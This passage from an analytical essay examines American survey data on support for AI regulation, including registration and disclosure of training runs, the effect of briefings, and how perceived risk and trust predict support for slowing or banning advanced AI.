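| Audits | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Disclosure of training | 72% | 74% | – |
| A new federal agency for AI | 74% | – | 80% |
| Treaty on large-scale AI | 77% | – | 77% |

Disclosure of training is the closest of these to registration, and it had the lowest support after a briefing in both years. Support rose from 72% to 74%, but chance alone could produce a gap of about three points between samples of this size. In 2024, only 63% scored disclosure above "just tolerable", so about nine of the 72 points came from people who rated it no higher than that.

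Support for disclosure was about the same as British support for registration, but opposition was much higher, at 27% in 2024 compared with 8% in Britain. Fewer than 1% of the Maryland respondents gave no answer, whereas 18% of the British respondents chose "don't know". If all 18% had opposed registration, the British split would have been 74% to 26%, almost identical to the Maryland results. The two questions concern different rules in different countries, so the match may be a coincidence. But it suggests that undecided people may lean against a rule when they have to choose, especially after hearing that it could expose trade secrets.

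### Did the briefing make a difference?

The treaty is the most useful comparison. In 2024 respondents read several paragraphs about what large-scale AI might do and how inspections would work, then an argument on each side. In 2026 the question mentioned only an international treaty "to regulate large-scale AI programs". Support was 77% both times. Support for pre-testing and audits was also within four points of its level after a briefing, although the short questions about them still stated a purpose, such as protecting privacy. Support for the federal agency was six points higher in the short survey, which may mean the arguments about bureaucracy and lobbying had reduced its support in 2024.

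This is only a rough comparison. The researchers did not assign people at random to a briefing or a short question, and two years of AI news separate the surveys. According to Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), they also chose to repeat policies that had won support from both parties in earlier surveys with briefings. Any rule that became unpopular once people heard the arguments would therefore have dropped out before 2026. The results suggest that support for popular AI rules doesn't depend on a briefing, but they leave open whether a briefing could turn people against a rule that sounds good at first.

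Registration could be such a rule, but the Maryland briefings don't show whether it is. They never explained what a training run is, how much computing it takes or why its size might matter, so a respondent could read the whole briefing without learning what a company would have to register. The disclosure proposal put "trained" in quotation marks and concentrated on where the data came from. It would apply when the government asked, possibly long after training had finished, while registration requires notice without a request.

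### What a briefing cannot correct

In ordinary polls, people often answer without having heard any case against a proposal. A briefing corrects for this serious weakness. According to the University of Maryland's announcement of the 2025 results, experts from each side reviewed the text to make sure it was balanced and used the strongest arguments in the debate. The opponents' arguments seem to be fair versions of what critics of regulation say.

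The researchers still decide what counts as background. In both surveys the comparison with drug testing first appears in the neutral briefing, before any argument, though whether AI resembles drugs is one of the main points in dispute. In the section on the treaty, respondents read that more than half of surveyed AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The section also mentioned sceptics but gave no figure for them. The arguments for pre-testing used examples of real victims, including people who lost their homes after being falsely accused of fraud, while the arguments against were mostly about principles and incentives. More than half the sample found the fraud argument "very convincing", compared with about a quarter for the highest-rated argument against.

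The researchers could not be sure that people had absorbed the text either, because the 2025 survey did not test what they had learned. It did remove respondents who rushed through the opening at about three times normal reading speed, and anyone who claimed to have won an Olympic gold medal in the past week. Respondents were volunteers from opt-in panels who read alone, so they could not ask an expert questions or hear other people's objections.

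### Risk and trust

If most people know little about training, something else must explain why some want much stricter rules than others. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, looked for an explanation in a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. They measured support for slowing AI development and for banning certain advanced systems on scales from 1 to 7. One of the bans directly concerned development. It would prohibit, worldwide, data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, and support for it averaged 4.64, slightly above the midpoint of 4.

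Bullock and colleagues then estimated how well different attitudes predicted support. Their coefficients are standardised. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people who are one standard deviation higher on the first measure tend to be half a standard deviation higher on the second, when the other factors are equal. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.)

| Factor | Effect on support for slowing AI | Effect on support for bans |
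|---|---|---|
| Seeing AI as a risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | no clear effect |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Education | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Perceived risk has by far the largest effect on support. Someone who scored 1.6 points higher on the seven-point risk scale would score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI (0.49 × 1.56) and almost a point higher on support for bans (0.59 × 1.63). Age, sex, education and the other background factors explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust and perceived risk raised this to 46%.

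Trust in government on its own had almost no correlation with support for either policy. The positive effect appears only in comparisons between people with similar levels of trust in companies and in the technology. That makes sense, because people who trust one institution tend to trust the others, and those who trust AI companies see less need for rules.

Bullock and colleagues point out that their data can't establish causation. Fear of AI may lead people to support a ban, or people who already want a ban may describe AI as dangerous to justify it. The question format probably also exaggerates the link. The risk and ban questions were all statements to agree with, so anyone inclined to agree with statements in general would score high on both.

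One pair of questions gives an idea of how strongly respondents were inclined to agree automatically. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support". The first averaged 4.90. Perfectly consistent answers would have put the second at 3.10, equally far below the midpoint of 4, but it averaged 3.40. The 0.3-point difference implies some automatic agreement, but much too little to explain the effect of perceived risk.

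The Maryland surveys also suggest that trust matters. Republican support for disclosure of training rose from 67% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, while Democratic support fell from 81% to 76%. Support for pre-testing shifted in the same way. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, and Republicans may have been happier to give information to a government run by their own side. They are unlikely to have been following the new administration's position, since the White House had just come out against regulating AI.

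### Two readings of uninformed support

One interpretation of these results is that people know AI might be dangerous, want somebody to watch the companies, and leave the details to those who understand them. Most of us treat medicines the same way. We want somebody to test them, even though we couldn't design a clinical trial ourselves. If so, supporting registration is a sensible opinion about oversight, even for someone who thinks chatbots are databases.

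A less flattering explanation is that people endorse any rule that sounds protective, agreeing when they hear words like "AI", "companies" and "must". If so, their answers are very weak evidence of what they think about registration, because a useless rule with a reassuring name would get as much support.

People who see more danger want stricter control, which supports the delegation explanation. Support also shifted between the parties when the presidency changed hands, which fits delegation because someone who delegates should care who will do the job. Slingshot's respondents also complained about the lack of regulation before anyone had suggested a rule for them to approve.

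The differences by education also suggest that ignorance doesn't explain the support. If it did, support should be strongest among people who know least. In the 2025 Maryland survey, 69% of people with no more than a high school education favoured disclosure of training, compared with 92% of those with postgraduate degrees. Independents, who had heard the least about AI, were at 61%, well below supporters of either party. Education is a poor measure of knowledge about AI, and Bullock and colleagues found that it made no difference to support for slowdowns or bans, but neither survey found that the least educated people were the most supportive of regulation.

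Other results fit the second reading better. At least half the Maryland sample found opposite arguments about disclosure convincing. Support for a treaty was the same whether or not people had read a definition of "large-scale AI". In 2018 Americans were about equally keen to see AI and robots managed carefully, though they knew the two were different. A delegator could have given all these answers, but so could somebody who was barely thinking about the content.

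The effect of strictness on support is harder to explain under the second reading. When other pollsters offered bans and pauses, which sound at least as protective as a register, support often fell sharply, especially if a milder rule was available. People evidently notice when a rule would stop something they might want, but they may not notice whether a mild rule would achieve anything.

A pollster could test this by comparing support for two mild rules, one of them useless. Everyone would first read a short explanation of training and take a quiz on it. Half the sample would then consider a rule requiring companies to report the size and purpose of each large training run, and the other half a rule requiring them to report only the name they have chosen for the model. People who delegate sensibly should support the first rule more, at least if they passed the quiz. If about 74% supported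 each rule, most of that support would come from the rules sounding protective.

Delegation better explains why people want oversight at all, but it also limits what a government can conclude from the 74%. Someone who leaves the details to experts has no opinion on whether the threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, or whether a company should report a run before it starts or after it ends. If officials decided that inspections would work better than a register, many people who supported registration would probably be just as satisfied.
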